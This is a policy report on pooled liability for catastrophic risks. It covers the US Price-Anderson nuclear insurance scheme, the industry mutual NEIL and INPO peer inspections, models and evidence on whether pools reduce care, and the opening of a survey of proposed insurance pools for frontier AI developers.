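American nuclear operators promise to pay for each other's accidents, but they pay most of the money only after an accident happens. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If damage from an accident exceeds that amount, the owners of every large reactor in the country owe a retrospective premium of up to about $158 million per reactor. The insurance and premiums together could provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount. Most proposals for an AI pool borrow from this design.

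Congress passed the Act because electricity companies and reactor makers were unwilling to enter the business with unlimited liability. At first the government promised them up to $500 million on top of their private insurance. Congress added retrospective premiums in 1975, capped at $5 million per reactor, and raised the cap to $63 million in 1988. As these premiums grew, they replaced the government's promise for large reactors. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to reactors licensed through 2065.

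### From one reactor's premium to $16 billion

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of US insurers and reinsurers, sells all the private liability cover. A site with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1 million for it in 2025, or 0.22% of the $500 million insured, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The Price-Anderson Act requires large reactors to carry as much insurance as private companies will sell on reasonable terms, so the $500 million isn't an estimate of how much harm an accident could do. In 1979, the available amount was only $140 million.

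The NRC must adjust the retrospective premium for inflation at least every five years. The latest adjustment (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2023) set the maximum at $158,026,000 per reactor. The NRC counted 95 reactors in the pool, 94 in operation and one at San Onofre, California, that closed long ago.

| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance at the site | | $0.50 billion |
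| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158.026 million | $15.01 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5%, if claims exceed the first two amounts | 95 × $7.901 million | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | $16.26 billion |

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) leaves out San Onofre and so arrives at about $16.1 billion. Papers on AI insurance often give an outdated figure of about $13 billion for the retrospective premiums. Congressional Research Service (2018) gave a maximum of $121.3 million for each of 102 reactors, which comes to $13 billion with the surcharge. The pool has lost reactors since then, but the premium has risen by 30%. Owners plan to restart three closed reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), and each one that rejoined the pool would add $158 million.

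Owners can pay the premium in instalments, which the NRC limits to $24.7 million per reactor per year. The 95 reactors would therefore contribute at most $2.35 billion a year, and a full premium would take more than six years to collect. If victims need the money sooner, under the statute the NRC is to ask Congress for an advance, or to borrow from the Treasury if Congress allows it. The government would then recover its money, with interest, from later instalments.

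An owner might also fail to pay. In 2004 GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* examined this risk because limited liability companies, which can shield their parents' assets, had started to own reactors. The NRC can guarantee the missing premiums and then recover the money by taking a claim on the plant and its revenue. It can also write its agreement with an owner so that the owner loses its licence if it defaults.

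This table shows how the scheme would divide the harm from accidents of different sizes at one reactor.

| Harm to the public | Private insurance | Retrospective premiums and surcharge | Cost per reactor | Left for Congress to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $47.4 million | $0 |
| $15 billion | $0.5 billion | $14.5 billion | $152.6 million | $0 |
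| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $15.8 billion | $165.9 million | $33.7 billion |

The operator that had the accident pays the same retrospective premium per reactor as every other operator. In the $5 billion case, a company with only that one reactor would bear about 1% of the cost above its private insurance. Premiums aren't adjusted for risk. They depend on the number of large reactors, with some exceptions. For example, six 120-megawatt reactors at one site count as one and would owe up to $165.9 million in total, instead of nearly $1 billion.

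### What victims can expect above the cap

For large reactors, the Act does not commit the government to paying a third layer of compensation, though many descriptions of the scheme include one. The Act caps the total owed by everyone responsible for an accident, so victims have no legal claim to anything more. Congress promises to review the accident and take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public in full.

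Once a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the Act gives the President 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the shortfall, suggestions for raising the money and at least one compensation plan. Special rules limit Senate debate on a plan to ten hours, so senators cannot delay a vote for long. But Congress can still reject every plan. It can also make the industry cover the shortfall, because the Act expressly leaves room for a new tax on reactor owners.

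After the court's finding, payments can't exceed 15% of the cap, or about $2.4 billion, without the court's approval. The plan for sharing out the rest must set some aside for injuries, such as cancers, that may not appear for years.

The confusion about the third layer probably comes from other parts of the Act, under which the government does pay automatically. Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts owe no retrospective premiums. They buy less insurance, and the government covers the remaining harm up to a total of $560 million. It also covers contractors at the Department of Energy's own nuclear sites, for up to $16.6 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the NRC as protecting reactor licensees in general against damages above the limit, but the statute gives that protection only to licensees whose required cover is below $560 million, which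 excludes large reactors because their owners must have far more.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster suggests how big the gap could be. Three reactors at the Japanese plant released radiation, and the harm to the public has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the US limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion if each reactor counted as a separate incident and every owner paid three full premiums. Compensation for the remaining harm, more than $42 billion, would depend on Congress. If a court treated the disaster as one incident, the limit would be $16.3 billion.

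### Why the operator's cover pays for everyone's mistakes

The operator's insurance and the retrospective premiums pay out after a nuclear accident no matter who caused it, even if the fault lies with a valve manufacturer, a construction firm or a maintenance contractor. Lawyers call this channelling. In many other countries victims can sue only the operator. In the United States they may be able to sue a supplier as well, but the operator's insurance covers the supplier, and all the claims count towards the same cap.

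Channelling spares victims a long dispute over which company was to blame and makes the risk easier to insure. If 50 suppliers each bought liability cover for the same reactor, one accident could bring claims on all 50 policies, and insurers would have to hold capital against every one. Trout argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that channelling reduces this build-up of exposure, which lets insurers offer more cover in total. Other US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family living near a plant has to claim through the Price-Anderson scheme.

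The drawback is that a supplier whose faulty valve caused a disaster might pay the victims nothing. The operator would have to police its suppliers through contracts and inspections.

Investors care about who is liable. In 2026, a $40 billion plan for Japan to help finance small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama stalled because Japanese lenders feared they might have to pay for a meltdown, according to *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a Financial Times story reposted by nuclear-news. US officials had given them only verbal assurances that they wouldn't.

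Operators also give up most of their legal defences after what the Act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning an accident with a severe release of radiation. They can't argue that they were careful, that the victim was careless or that a public body is immune from lawsuits. They also can't argue that a claim is too late if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. Victims still have to prove that the accident harmed them, which is difficult for a cancer with many possible causes. Operators can still object that a claimant did nothing to limit the damage. The waivers apply only up to the cap, and operators keep their ordinary defences after smaller accidents.

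### What insurers paid after Three Mile Island

The largest test of the scheme came in March 1979, when a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had money available by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they didn't spend, and people sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

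The insurers later settled a class action over economic losses, and the last of the litigation ended in 2003. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the private insurance at the site, so other reactor owners owed nothing. No US accident since has used up the private insurance. The scheme has shown that it can pay small claims quickly, but it has never had to collect money from reactor owners for another owner's accident.

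The accident cost the plant's owner far more than it cost the public. Cleaning up the wrecked reactor took over a decade and cost roughly $1 billion, and the Act covered none of that expense.

### A separate mutual for the plants

The NRC responded by requiring insurance for the plants themselves. Each site must have at least $1.06 billion of cover to pay for stabilising and decontaminating the reactor after an accident. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the electricity companies' mutual, currently provides it. NEIL also covers other damage to the plants and income lost while they are shut down.

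| | Liability scheme | NEIL |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the money | Injured or evacuated members of the public, and owners of damaged property | The plant's owner |
| Source of the requirement | Price-Anderson Act | NRC regulation |
| Money available at once | $500 million per site from private insurers | NEIL's own capital and reinsurance |
| Extra payment by members after a loss | Up to $165.9 million per reactor | Up to 10 times each member's annual premium |

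NEIL aims to hold enough capital to survive two losses of the maximum size, according to the insurance rating agency AM Best. On top of that capital, it can demand extra payments from its members after a bad year. Under a 2001 policy for the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors, the annual premium was $1,323,600 and NEIL could demand up to five times as much, or about $6.6 million. The multiple is now ten, so the same premium could lead to a demand for up to $13.2 million. Members must have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral, AM Best reports, which reduces the risk that they couldn't pay.

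### Inspections by the competition

Nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant roughly every two years. They watch operators at work and examine maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, training and management. INPO then grades the plant and tells its managers what to fix. It keeps the grades confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's.

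An operator can't easily refuse these visits. It needs property insurance to keep its licence, only NEIL sells that insurance, and NEIL requires its members to join INPO. For the same reasons, expulsion from INPO would be a very serious threat.

NEIL also takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums, so a poorly graded plant can expect to pay more. NEIL doesn't publish the difference, but it is probably modest. If a bad grade had raised the South Texas plant's premium by half in 2001, the plant would have paid about $660,000 more a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns more than that in a day. So managers have a much stronger financial reason to avoid a long shutdown than to earn a discount.

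Pressure from other companies may matter more. As in the shipowners' clubs, every member has some reason to want careless members to improve. The companies also depend on each other's reputations, because one disaster could turn the public and regulators against all of them. The title of the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1996 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this dependence.

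Rees described how a company ignored INPO's warnings about its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years before the NRC shut it down in 1987, after operators had slept on duty. INPO took the unusual step of sharing its criticisms with the company's board and the NRC, and both the chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Trout cites Rees and a 2022 dissertation by J. E. Gudgel as finding INPO very effective. US reactors did become more reliable. In 1980 they generated less than 60% of the electricity they could have produced at full power, and since the early 2000s they have generated around 90%. Emergency shutdowns have also become much rarer. But the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained decades of experience, and some plants changed owners. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear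 Safety* (2014) found that safety didn't get worse, and on some measures improved, at plants whose new owners sold power in competitive markets.

There is no comparison group of similar American plants that INPO didn't inspect, so INPO's share of the improvement is unknown. INPO has also missed serious problems. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, acid ate a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel before repair workers noticed it in 2002. The case for peer review is stronger for everyday discipline, where inspectors can see results, than for the rare failures that could cause a catastrophe.

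NEIL and the liability insurers also carry out their own inspections. NEIL's loss prevention department, which AM Best calls effective, uses a panel of nuclear engineers. American Nuclear Insurers sends specialists to plants and shares their recommendations with the operators.

### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Critics argue that the cap makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is, because it lets nuclear companies avoid the full cost of their worst accidents. Some of these critics are free-market economists who usually oppose regulation. In *Trump Sweetens the Nuclear Energy Pot, But Will Anyone Play?*, a Cato Institute post, Firey (2026) counts the Act among the government's "breaks" for the industry.

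Estimates of the subsidy differ enormously:

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell, 1990 | About $22 million under the 1988 rules |
| Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes, 1998 | About $2.3 million |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2008 | About $600,000 |

Dubin and Rothwell used the premiums for private cover to infer how likely insurers thought much larger accidents were, and then calculated the expected harm above the liability cap. Heyes and Liston-Heyes used the same method but corrected an error in the calculation, which cut the result by about 90%. The method relies on a long extrapolation, because the price of covering the first few hundred million dollars of harm provides little information about accidents that cost hundreds of times more. The Congressional Budget Office concluded that the subsidy was worth less than 1% of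 the cost of electricity from a new reactor.

A simple calculation shows why the answers vary so much. The expected annual subsidy for a reactor is roughly the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm above the cap:

Subsidy = p × (H − C)

If an accident would cause harm (H) of $100 billion and the cap (C) is $16.3 billion, the excess is $83.7 billion. If the annual chance of such an accident (p) is 1 in 100,000 per reactor, the subsidy is $837,000 a year for each reactor, close to the Congressional Budget Office's figure. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the subsidy is $8.4 million. The world's reactors have had two accidents on this scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years, which would suggest the higher chance, but Chernobyl's design was much more dangerous than any American reactor's. Even $8.4 million would add only about a tenth of a cent to each kilowatt-hour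 from a large reactor.

Defenders of the Act reply that it gives victims a dependable source of money at little cost to the taxpayer. Trout adds that a company may lack the money to pay damages whether or not its liability is capped. If Congress abolished the cap, an operator with $5 billion of assets would go bankrupt after a $50 billion accident, and victims might receive less than the $16.3 billion they can count on now. Japan had no cap at the time of the Fukushima accident, and its government still had to help fund compensation. Japanese law still requires an operator to have only ¥120 billion of financial security, less than $1 billion at recent exchange rates.

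This is a good reason to keep the pool, but it doesn't prove that the subsidy is zero. Some reactor owners are large enough to pay more than their share of the premiums, and the cap protects their remaining assets. The industry still considers the cap essential for building new reactors, which suggests that investors value it. Congress could remove some of this advantage by charging operators an annual fee for the risk above the cap, but it would first have to choose among competing estimates of that risk.

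## Do pooled funds make firms less careful?

A pooled fund probably makes a firm less careful if it pays for harm the firm could have paid for itself and charges the firm the same amount however careful it is. The oil levies and the nuclear operators' retrospective premiums don't depend on how careful a firm is. But if each member's contribution depends on its own risk, a firm too small to pay for a catastrophe may have more reason to prevent one inside the pool than outside it. Economists have worked out the theory in some detail, but most of the good evidence comes from small, frequent losses, especially leaks from underground tanks at petrol stations.

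### A small model

Suppose a firm spends x a year on care, such as inspections, training and better equipment. Its chance of causing a disaster that year is p(x), which falls as x rises. The disaster would do harm H, and the firm has assets A. Without a pool, the most the firm can lose is the smaller of H and A. If it considers only money, it chooses x to minimise

x + p(x)·min(H, A)

A firm spends on care until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar. This happens when −p′(x)·min(H, A) = 1, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of a catastrophe, H is the harm it would cause, and A is the firm's assets. The socially optimal level of spending satisfies −p′(x)·H = 1. If A is smaller than H, the firm is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm, and it spends too little on care.

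In a pool, the firm pays a retention R after its own accident, the pool pays the rest, and the firm owes a contribution c. It now minimises

x + p(x)·R + c

If c is fixed, the firm owes it whatever x is, so c doesn't affect how much care the firm takes. The firm stops spending when −p′(x)·R = 1. It takes less care than it would alone if R is below min(H, A), and the same care if R equals min(H, A). R can't usefully go higher, because the firm couldn't pay it, so a pool with a flat contribution can at best leave care unchanged.

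If the contribution instead equals the expected loss that the firm imposes on the pool, c = p(x)·(H − R), the firm minimises the full cost to society, x + p(x)·H, even though it could never pay H itself.

Members can also share the loss after an accident, as the nuclear operators would. If N members equally split the part of a loss H above the retention R, a firm pays R + (H − R)/N after its own accident and (H − R)/N after another member's. Its care affects only the chance of its own accident, so it stops spending on care when −p′(x)·[R + (H − R)/N] = 1.

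The table applies these rules to an invented firm with $4 billion of assets that could cause $10 billion of harm. The retention is $1 billion. With no spending on care, the firm has a 1% chance of a disaster each year, and every further $3.5 million a year roughly halves that chance. (The exact formula is p(x) = 0.01·e^(−x/5), with x in millions of dollars.)

| Arrangement | Firm's stake in its own accident | Spending on care per year | Chance of disaster per year |
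|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | $4 billion | $10.4 million | 1 in 800 |
| Flat contribution | $1 billion | $3.5 million | 1 in 200 |
| 50 members share the loss afterwards | $1.18 billion | $4.3 million | 1 in 236 |
| 5 members share the loss afterwards | $2.8 billion | $8.6 million | 1 in 560 |
| Contribution equal to expected loss | $10 billion, mostly through the contribution | $15.0 million | 1 in 2,000 |

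Compared with having no pool, the flat pool makes a disaster four times as likely, while the fully risk-rated pool makes it less than half as likely. The risk-rated pool is also inexpensive for the firm, which would contribute about $4.5 million a year. Real firms won't follow this formula, so the ranking of the options matters more than the figures.

Sharing losses among five firms weakens the incentive to be careful much less than sharing them among 50, because each firm still bears a fair part of the cost of its own accident. Each firm also has a $1.8 billion stake in every other member's accidents, which gives it a reason to check on the other members, as nuclear operators do through peer inspections. But a member that paid for such checks alone would get only part of the benefit, so the members would have to organise them together.

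The model leaves out future profits, which owners of a bankrupt firm lose along with its present assets, so A should include both. This makes an uninsured firm more careful than its balance sheet suggests. A flat pool can also do more harm than the table shows, because a firm that expects to survive its own disaster no longer has those profits at risk.

### What Shavell's work adds

The model simplifies work by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *On Liability and Insurance* (1982), Shavell asked how insurance changes the incentive to take care, both when insurers know how their customers behave and when they don't. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), he extended the analysis to firms and people who couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause.

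Firms that can't pay for all the harm they might cause have little reason to insure themselves. In one of Shavell's examples, someone with $30,000 of assets could cause $100,000 of harm. If they bought full cover, 70% of the premium would go towards the $70,000 they would never have to pay anyway. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral injurer who can't pay for the full harm never buys liability insurance voluntarily. A risk-rated pool has the same problem, because the firms whose behaviour it would improve most gain least by joining, so it would probably have to be compulsory.

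Shavell found that compulsory insurance can increase or reduce the care firms take, depending on whether insurers can observe that care and price accordingly. If they can, a fully insured firm takes the efficient amount of care. If they can't, it takes none, because it pays the same premium regardless and loses nothing in an accident. In his example, an electricity company worth $200 million must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the company trains its operators, the company has no reason to train them properly. Without the policy, it would at least have had its own $200 million at risk.

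A pool that charges its members a flat contribution gives them the same incentive as an insurer that can't observe how careful they are, even if the pool's staff know which members are careless.

Governments could instead require a firm to own a minimum amount of assets before it enters a risky business. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) points out that this can shut out firms that ought to operate. His earlier paper describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but has an expected harm of only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million of assets would exclude an operator who was willing to pay the whole $100,000. Safety regulation avoids that problem, but its success depends on how well the regulator can write the rules, and a firm that obeys them still doesn't pay for the harm it is expected to cause. Shavell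 thought each remedy was imperfect and suggested that a combination would work best.

### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

The closest thing to an experiment on this question began in the late 1980s, when new federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, either with at least $1 million of insurance per incident or through an equivalent state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana all set up funds. Owners typically paid such funds about $100 per tank each year, whatever the tank's age or condition, and a fuel tax of about 1 cent a gallon supplied most of the money.

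By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks.

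Private insurers charged far more for dangerous tanks. In 2004, one large insurer charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. At those prices, a station that replaced three 25-year-old tanks with new ones would save about $3,300 a year. Yin and colleagues estimated that bringing a replacement forward by a year would cost the owner about $2,700, so many privately insured owners would save money by replacing their old tanks early, while owners covered by a state fund had no such saving.

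| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues calculated that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years. At an average cleanup cost of $125,000, avoiding those leaks saved about $400 million.

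About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from sites that eventually closed. The two states closed sites at nearly the same rate, but Michigan's owners closed leakier sites and closed them sooner. The other half came from sites that stayed open. Michigan's owners cut the number of tanks in service at these sites by 16%, while the number in Illinois barely changed.

The size of the effect depends on the method of comparison. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have ended at about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. The actual rate was 2.56, which is 0.94 lower. By this comparison, the improvement would still be substantial, but it would be 14% of the starting rate instead of 23%, or roughly 2,000 fewer leaks over the eight years instead of 3,000.

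The result is also uncertain because only one state changed its policy. Anything else that happened in Michigan around 1995 could have affected it, and the study's standard errors don't account for that. Installation dates were missing for 53% of tanks in Illinois and 64% in Indiana, so the figures on active sites are less reliable than the overall leak rates. Privately insured owners might also have hidden more leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely, because inspectors test the ground when a tank closes and federal fines for failing to report a leak were $11,000 a day. They asked other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their own funds.

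The state funds rarely refused to pay, which was part of the problem. Owners were supposed to meet federal technical standards to qualify, but an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that paying for cleanups was "a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice". A fund that exists to help victims can't easily punish a careless member by withholding money, because the victims would suffer too. Any penalty has to fall on the member, through either a higher contribution beforehand or a bill afterwards.

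Private insurance also left some costs uncovered. North Carolina DEQ (2005), the state's environmental agency, noted that a state that closes its fund still has to find money for contamination that already exists.

*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) looked at the same industry and concluded that insurance could work where fines and safety mandates didn't. Small firms escaped fines by declaring bankruptcy, and many ignored the mandates. Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of Texas oil and gas producers supports this. When the state began requiring producers to insure against the cost of environmental damage, about 6% left the market immediately, and pollution fell sharply. In both industries, the insurance requirement worked partly by removing the firms or sites that caused the most trouble.

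### Did the US oil law reduce spills?

Tanker spills have become much rarer since the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but the Act changed so many things at once that nobody can say how much its fund contributed. ITOPF, which advises tanker owners on pollution, counted an average of about 25 spills a year of more than 700 tonnes worldwide in the 1970s, 9 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s, 3 in the 2000s and 2 in the 2010s. The largest drop came before the Act, and the later figures also cover countries where shipowners' liability is much lower than in the United States.

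The amount of oil spilled in US waters fell quickly after 1990. When a National Research Council committee reviewed the evidence in 1998, double-hulled tankers were still a minority of the fleet, so they could explain little of that early drop. The committee pointed to owners' awareness of what a spill could now cost them, and to stricter checks by ports and by the oil companies that charter ships. This fits the view that liability makes owners careful, but the Exxon Valdez disaster had also frightened the industry, and some of the improvement would probably have happened without a new law.

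Double hulls did more to reduce spills in later years. Yip, Talley and Jin (2011) studied US Coast Guard records of vessel accidents from 2001 to 2008 and estimated that a double hull reduced the average spill by 62% for tankers and 20% for tank barges. Their estimate covers only the oil that escapes after an accident, so it can't show whether captains and owners also had fewer accidents.

The levy itself probably had no effect on safety. Congress let it lapse from the end of 1994 to 2006, and US tanker spills stayed low throughout. The model would predict no effect from a flat contribution that most shipowners never paid.

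### Terrorism insurers and banks

A government backstop can also make insurers less careful. In *The effects of government intervention on the market for corporate terrorism insurance*, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2011) compared how US insurers spread their property risks and their terrorism risks, for which the government provides free reinsurance. Using data on policies bought by hundreds of companies, they found that the federal programme led insurers to diversify their terrorism cover less. An insurer with too many policies in the same few streets could lose a great deal in one attack, but taxpayers would initially bear most of the loss above its deductible.

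This is good evidence that the programme affects insurers' choices, though some of the gap could reflect demand, since businesses in big cities are the most eager to buy terrorism cover. It provides little evidence about whether building owners take fewer precautions. Britain's pool now responds directly to the same problem by charging insurers more for risky concentrations of property.

Deposit insurance has a longer record. It protects savers if their bank fails, so they have less reason to avoid reckless banks. Economists have worried for decades that a flat premium encourages banks to take more risks. Kansas ran a state scheme in the early twentieth century, and the banks that joined failed more often than other banks. But as Yin and colleagues note, researchers couldn't tell whether insurance had made those banks reckless or reckless banks had been keener to join.

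Until 1993 every bank in the US federal scheme paid the same rate, although the economist Allan Meltzer had suggested charging according to risk in 1967. The new risk-based rates ran from 23 to 31 cents per $100 of deposits, so the riskiest banks paid only about a third more than the safest. By comparison, the fuel tank insurer's highest price was ten times its lowest. Once the fund reached its target size in the mid-1990s, the lowest rate fell to zero while the highest was 27 cents. This widened the gap in rates, but more than 90% of banks qualified for the lowest one and paid nothing for about a decade. The same could easily happen to an industry pool. When its reserve is full, members will ask why they are still paying, and once contributions fall to zero, the pool can't lower them further to reward careful firms.

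Hovakimian, Kane and Laeven (2003) compared banks in 56 countries during the 1990s. They found that deposit insurance tended to let banks shift more risk onto the insurer, but less so where the scheme charged risk-based premiums, limited its cover or left depositors with part of the loss. Countries that designed their schemes well may also have supervised their banks well, so scheme design probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

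### When do insurers reduce harm overall?

Insurance has two opposing effects on care. It creates moral hazard, but insurers also have reasons to inspect their customers, reward precautions and refuse the worst risks. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, offers a framework for judging which effect will be larger. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which he says did not fund the research.)

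Trout first asks what is wrong with firms' incentives before they buy insurance. If firms already took the right amount of care, insurance could only make things worse. It can help when they take too little. Firms may be judgment-proof or expect a government rescue. Managers may not stay in their jobs long enough to worry about a disaster that might come in 30 years. Safety research may help a firm's rivals as much as the firm that spent heavily on it. Trout thinks insurance has the most to offer where a rare disaster would injure people who aren't the firm's customers, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant, because they can't avoid the danger by refusing to buy the product.

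The next question is whether insurers will actually do the work. Trout expects more effort when:

- the customers are a few large companies, which makes each one worth inspecting
- the policy is so large that the insurer can't afford to wait for claims before learning about the risk
- the insurer specialises in the field or is a mutual, so that policyholders benefit directly from fewer losses
- the law on liability is clear and strict, which makes it harder to save money with lawyers than with safety measures

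When Trout applies this to frontier AI developers, he finds little sign that the major ones are judgment-proof in the traditional sense. That conclusion is reasonable for losses of a few billion dollars, but even the richest firm is judgment-proof if the harm is big enough, as he acknowledges in his general discussion. He is more worried about the race for market share, overconfident founders and safety research that benefits competitors. He thinks insurance could make the industry considerably more careful, but expects that governments would have to intervene for that to happen.

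The framework is useful for sorting cases, but Trout relies mostly on economic theory and says he makes no attempt to quantify these effects. The studies he collects have mixed results. In one, safer drivers were more likely to let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount, and monitoring made them about 30% safer still. In another, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence that car insurance creates moral hazard.

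### Why did cyber insurers do so little?

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. Insurers had two decades to improve their customers' security, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers' efforts were largely ineffective. They say this was because risk was hard to measure and insurers feared losing customers if they asked too many questions.

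Most insurers relied on long questionnaires about a company's defences. A company could truthfully say that it used encryption or multi-factor authentication (a second check at login, such as a code sent to a phone) without revealing that it had set them up badly. Insurers could have sent experts to look, but brokers and customers preferred a quick form and might have gone to a rival that offered one. So insurers mostly set premiums by revenue or industry. A company that spent more on security often paid no less for insurance, much like the owner of a new fuel tank under a state fund.

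Cyber insurers also had little data. Companies rarely had to report attacks other than thefts of personal data, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Even insurers' own claims files were often incomplete. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been missing, in case the information was used against the customer in court. This prevented insurers from learning which safeguards worked.

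Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives insurers more credit, arguing that their nervousness about cyberattacks helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it, along with firewalls and encryption. The two accounts are compatible, because an insurer can require a common safeguard that a customer either has or lacks and still be unable to tell which of two customers is safer.

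Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar trouble with AI, where there is little agreement about which safeguards work and few experts who could check them. They prefer laws that require companies to report incidents, which would also help insurers. Trout cites their work and shares their concern about lawyers concealing evidence. He differs mainly in thinking that a specialist insurer with a few large customers could avoid the pressures that kept cyber insurers from looking closely. That is plausible, because a compulsory mutual has no competitors that could attract its customers with a shorter application form. But its members would also own it, and they might vote for lenient inspections.

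### How much of this applies to rare catastrophes?

The fuel tank results depend on a risk that insurers could observe and price. Michigan had roughly 1,600 leaks a year before the change, enough to show within months that old steel tanks leak more than new fibreglass ones. An inspector can also see how old a tank is and whether it has two walls. Driving is similar because accidents are frequent and devices can record a driver's speed. A bank's risk is harder to judge, but an insurer can learn a good deal from its accounts.

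Catastrophes provide almost no data of this kind. Suppose one firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 1 in 100 chance. The safer firm has a 98% chance of getting through 20 years without a disaster, and the other has an 82% chance. A clean record hardly distinguishes them, so a discount for years without a claim, which works well for drivers, would reward both firms almost equally.

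The pool would have to base premiums on firms' precautions instead of their results, as the fuel tank insurers did when they charged less for double walls. But those insurers knew from thousands of leaks that double walls helped. Trout notes that insurers already use models to price hurricanes, cyberattacks and epidemics that differ from any that have happened. He finds that they generally manage when they know what they are uncertain about, but struggle with dangers nobody has thought of.

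Pricing doesn't have to be perfect to help, however. Suppose that only a fraction t of the firm's expected loss to the pool shows up in its contribution, and the rest of the contribution is flat. Its stake in its own accident is then R + t(H − R). The pool makes the firm more careful than it would be alone if this exceeds A, or

t > (A − R)/(H − R)

The invented firm, with $4 billion of assets, a $1 billion retention and $10 billion of possible harm, would be more careful with a pool than without one only if its contribution captured more than one-third of the pool's expected loss (t > 1/3). If the contribution captured half, the yearly chance of a disaster would be about 1 in 1,100, compared with 1 in 800 without a pool and 1 in 2,000 with perfect pricing.

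A higher retention makes the test easier to pass. At $3 billion, the pool needs to capture only a seventh of the expected loss. But the formula counts only changes in a firm's real risk. Many cyber insurance customers could satisfy their insurers by filling in forms. If a firm can lower its pool contribution the same way, t may be close to zero however elaborate the pricing looks, and nearly all of the incentive has to come from the retention.

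## Who has proposed a pool for AI, and how would it work?

Since 2024, researchers, lawyers and insurers have proposed at least nine ways to share the cost of very large AI losses. None had led to a working pool by May 2026, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a comparison of ways to insure AI. In most plans, the developer or its insurer pays the first part of a loss. They differ mainly in who pays next: other AI developers, the businesses that use AI, or taxpayers.

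### Making developers liable, then making them insure

Cristian Trout has written or co-written five of the proposals. In the first, from 2024, Trout argued that developers of frontier models should bear limited, strict and exclusive liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause, or could easily have caused, a catastrophic loss. The law might define these events by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the threat involved (such as a biological weapon) or the damage to critical infrastructure.

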